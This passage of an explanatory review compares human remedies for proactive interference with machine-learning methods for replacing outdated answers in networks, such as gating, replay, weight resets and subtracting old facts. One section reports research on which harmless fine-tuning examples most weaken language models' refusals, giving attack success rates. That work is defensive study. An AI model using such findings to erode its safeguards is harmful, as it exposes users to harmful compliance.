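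Flesch, Nagy and colleagues reproduced the human pattern with two changes to the network. The first makes the task signal "sluggish", so that some of it carries over from earlier trials. If 80% carries over each time, most of the signal still points to the old task on the first trial after a switch, but only about 11% does after ten trials in the same block. With mixed practice, the signal is nearly always a mixture of both tasks. The second change strengthens the connections between a task signal and the internal units that carry information relevant to that task. Each rule ends up with its own units, so learning one no longer overwrites the other.

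This arrangement is called gating. Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, built a simpler version for a task about which of two people was more popular or more competent. Their gate assigned half of the network's internal units to popularity and the other half to competence. Blocked practice on the second question erased what the network had learned about the first unless the gate was present. Adding a strong carry-over of the old signal made mixed practice less effective, as in people.

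Russin and colleagues set up the gate by hand and Flesch and colleagues had their network learn one, but in both cases the input still identified which task applied. That information is often missing when a fact changes. A question about Velm's mayor rarely comes with a date, and a gate that keeps Arlen and Brisa in separate units doesn't help the network choose between them.

Both studies also aimed to preserve old learning, which is the wrong goal if the old rule is obsolete. Training a model on both old and new answers to the same question would only teach it to give each answer some of the time. If each example included a date or version number, the model could learn when each answer applies. A developer who wants the old answer gone should leave it out of the training mixture, but still include unrelated old material the model should keep.

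Spacing is harder to apply to language models. In Underwood and Ekstrand's experiment, interference disappeared when people had spread their learning of the old list over four days. Those days included sleep and changes of setting, but a network does not change during a pause in training, so spacing its practice has to mean putting other examples between the repetitions. Pretraining already spaces out most old facts this way, and it is not clear whether this helps a model distinguish them from facts it learned in one short burst of fine-tuning.

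### Sleep and replay

Most research on sleep and interference concerns retroactive interference, where sleep protects memory of an old list from a newer one. Abel and Bäuml studied both retroactive and proactive interference in *Sleep can reduce proactive interference* (2014). People studied either one list of word pairs or two competing lists, and were tested twelve hours later, after a day awake or a night asleep. Sleep made no difference for people who had studied one list, but it reduced proactive and retroactive interference by similar amounts for those who had studied two.

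This result is encouraging, but earlier studies had found no effect of sleep on proactive interference, and Abel and Bäuml chose a procedure that would produce a lot of interference. The day and night conditions also differ in the time of the test and in what people do before it. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because single lists were unaffected.

Abel and Bäuml suggest that the brain reactivates memories during sleep, which makes them more stable. Flesch and colleagues describe an account in which one part of the brain records new events quickly and later replays them to another part that learns slowly. Mixing replayed memories with current experience lets the slower part find connections that suit both. The same idea has influenced machine learning, where programs that play Atari games store past moments of play and train on them again. This helped one system learn dozens of games.

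Replay in networks mainly prevents old abilities from disappearing. If the stored examples include outdated answers, replay will strengthen the answers developers want to replace, so a developer would have to delete or relabel those examples first. Sleep seems to help people with two competing lists without anyone removing the old one, but ordinary replay has no obvious way to do this.

### Shrinking and resetting weights

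Some remedies have no clear human counterpart because they change a network's weights directly. The simplest is "shrink and perturb", which Ash and Adams proposed for their warm-started image networks. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. In their experiments, the networks regained much of the accuracy lost to warm-starting and still trained faster than fresh networks.

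In the one-weight example, an old answer at −1 delayed the new answer at +1 by 6.6 steps. Multiplying the weight by 0.4 first would move it to −0.4 and cut the delay to 3.2 steps. But the method also shrinks everything else the network has learned by the same factor. An image classifier can relearn quickly if its old training images are still available, but a language model would probably need a lot of further pretraining.

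Nikishin and colleagues used a more drastic version on simulated robots. They periodically reset the last layers of the network to random weights but kept the record of past attempts. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the network could train on that record again. The remedy therefore depends on keeping good data from before the reset.

Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, makes much smaller changes. It has four steps:

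1. After each training step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score for every internal unit, based on how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are.
2. It ignores units that it has replaced recently, so that new ones have time to learn.
3. It selects a tiny fraction of the remaining units, starting with the least useful.
4. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately change the network's output by adding noise.

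If a layer had 2,000 eligible units and the algorithm replaced one in 100,000 of them per step, it would replace a unit about every 50 steps. Replacing units this way kept networks able to learn over thousands of tasks without much disrupting what they were currently doing. The method treats loss of plasticity, but it is unlikely to dislodge an entrenched answer, because the units that produce an answer the network uses constantly will have high scores and the algorithm won't replace them.

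Another method builds resets into pretraining. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) repeatedly erases the layer that converts each piece of text into numbers. The rest of the network keeps its weights and has to learn to work with a layer that keeps being reset. When researchers later taught the model a new language by training a new version of that layer, it learned faster than a model pretrained without resets and did better with little data, especially in languages very different from English.

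That is good evidence that a network can learn to be easier to change. But developers have to plan for the method from the beginning, since they cannot add it after pretraining. Adapting to a new language also depends more on learning new words than on removing old facts. The method deliberately keeps most of the network intact, including any outdated knowledge stored there.

### Subtracting the old answer

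*Forgetting before Learning* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) deals with the replacement of facts more directly. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the old facts, to find out which way the weights move when those facts get stronger. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

weakened weights = original weights − λ × (weights after training on the old facts − original weights)

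The number λ sets how much of the change to subtract. In the one-weight example, extra training on the old answer might move the weight from −1 to −1.3, a change of −0.3. With λ = 1, subtracting that change from the original weight would leave it at −0.7, closer to the new answer at +1. Finally, the method trains the weakened model on the new facts.

On two collections of facts, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts alone. Of all these methods, it gives the most direct support for the idea that old answers get in the way, because both versions learn the same new answers and only one has its old answers weakened first. The evidence is not conclusive, because preparing the weakened model also involved the questions themselves, and subtracting any change related to them might make their answers easier to alter. A useful control would subtract the change produced by training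 on the same questions with random wrong answers.

The main risk is damage to related knowledge. The change that strengthens "Arlen is the mayor of Velm" may also strengthen other facts about Arlen, so a large λ could damage those too. The method also requires a list of the old facts, which developers will not have for every habit. And an old answer may remain in the weights after the model stops giving it; researchers have recovered old answers from edited models.

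### Choosing which examples to train on

Developers can also try to avoid reviving old behaviour. Bach and colleagues looked for the harmless training examples that most weaken a model's refusals. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. They then used different methods to choose 3,000 of 15,000 harmless examples, fine-tuned models on each selection, and measured how often attacks got the models to comply with harmful requests.

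| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Their method applies this to each batch of examples. It first drops those on which the model's error is unusually high or low, which avoids about a third of the gradient calculations. It then calculates gradients for the rest and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. After Qwen3-4B had learned four tasks in a row, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time with this method, 11.8% with random selection and 16.6% with standard fine-tuning.

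Choosing the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points across three models. Stricter selection does not always lower task scores, however. When the method kept a tenth of each batch instead of a fifth, Qwen3-4B became safer and its task score rose from 58.1 to 59.3.

The examples with large gradients were often questions that called for a very short answer, where the model would normally write a long one. Because such examples conflict with the model's usual behavior, gradient selection is useful for preserving that behavior while teaching unrelated skills, but it is a poor choice for replacing an old answer. In the one-weight example, the gradient is twice as large for a network that starts with the old answer as for one that starts with none. A filter that removes large gradients would therefore tend to discard the examples most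 needed to correct the old answer.

### How the remedies compare

| Human remedy | Machine counterpart | Strength of evidence | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling each list before the next | Evaluating a model between rounds of training | Strong in people for better recall, weaker for reduced interference; cannot work in a model by itself | Recall changes a person's memory, but evaluation leaves weights unchanged |
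| Remembering that an answer changed | Training on old-to-new statements | Good in people; only indirect evidence from prompts in models | The statements may strengthen the old answer |
| Practising rules in separate blocks | Mixed practice, or separate units for each rule | Good in people and small networks for keeping two rules apart | An obsolete rule should disappear, not survive beside the new one |
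| Spreading practice over days | Putting other examples between repetitions | Limited in people; indirect in models | A pause does not change a network |
| Sleeping after learning | Replaying stored examples | Limited in people for proactive interference; good in networks for preventing forgetting | Replay strengthens outdated answers unless developers remove them |
| None | Shrinking or resetting weights | Good in small networks that have become hard to train | Resets can erase useful knowledge or miss the old answer |
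| None | Repeated resets of one layer during pretraining | Good for learning new languages | Outdated facts can survive in the other layers |
| None | Subtracting old facts before teaching new ones | Promising, and the closest test of interference | Developers need a list of the old facts |
| None | Avoiding examples with large gradients | Good for preserving refusals | The filter may remove the corrections |
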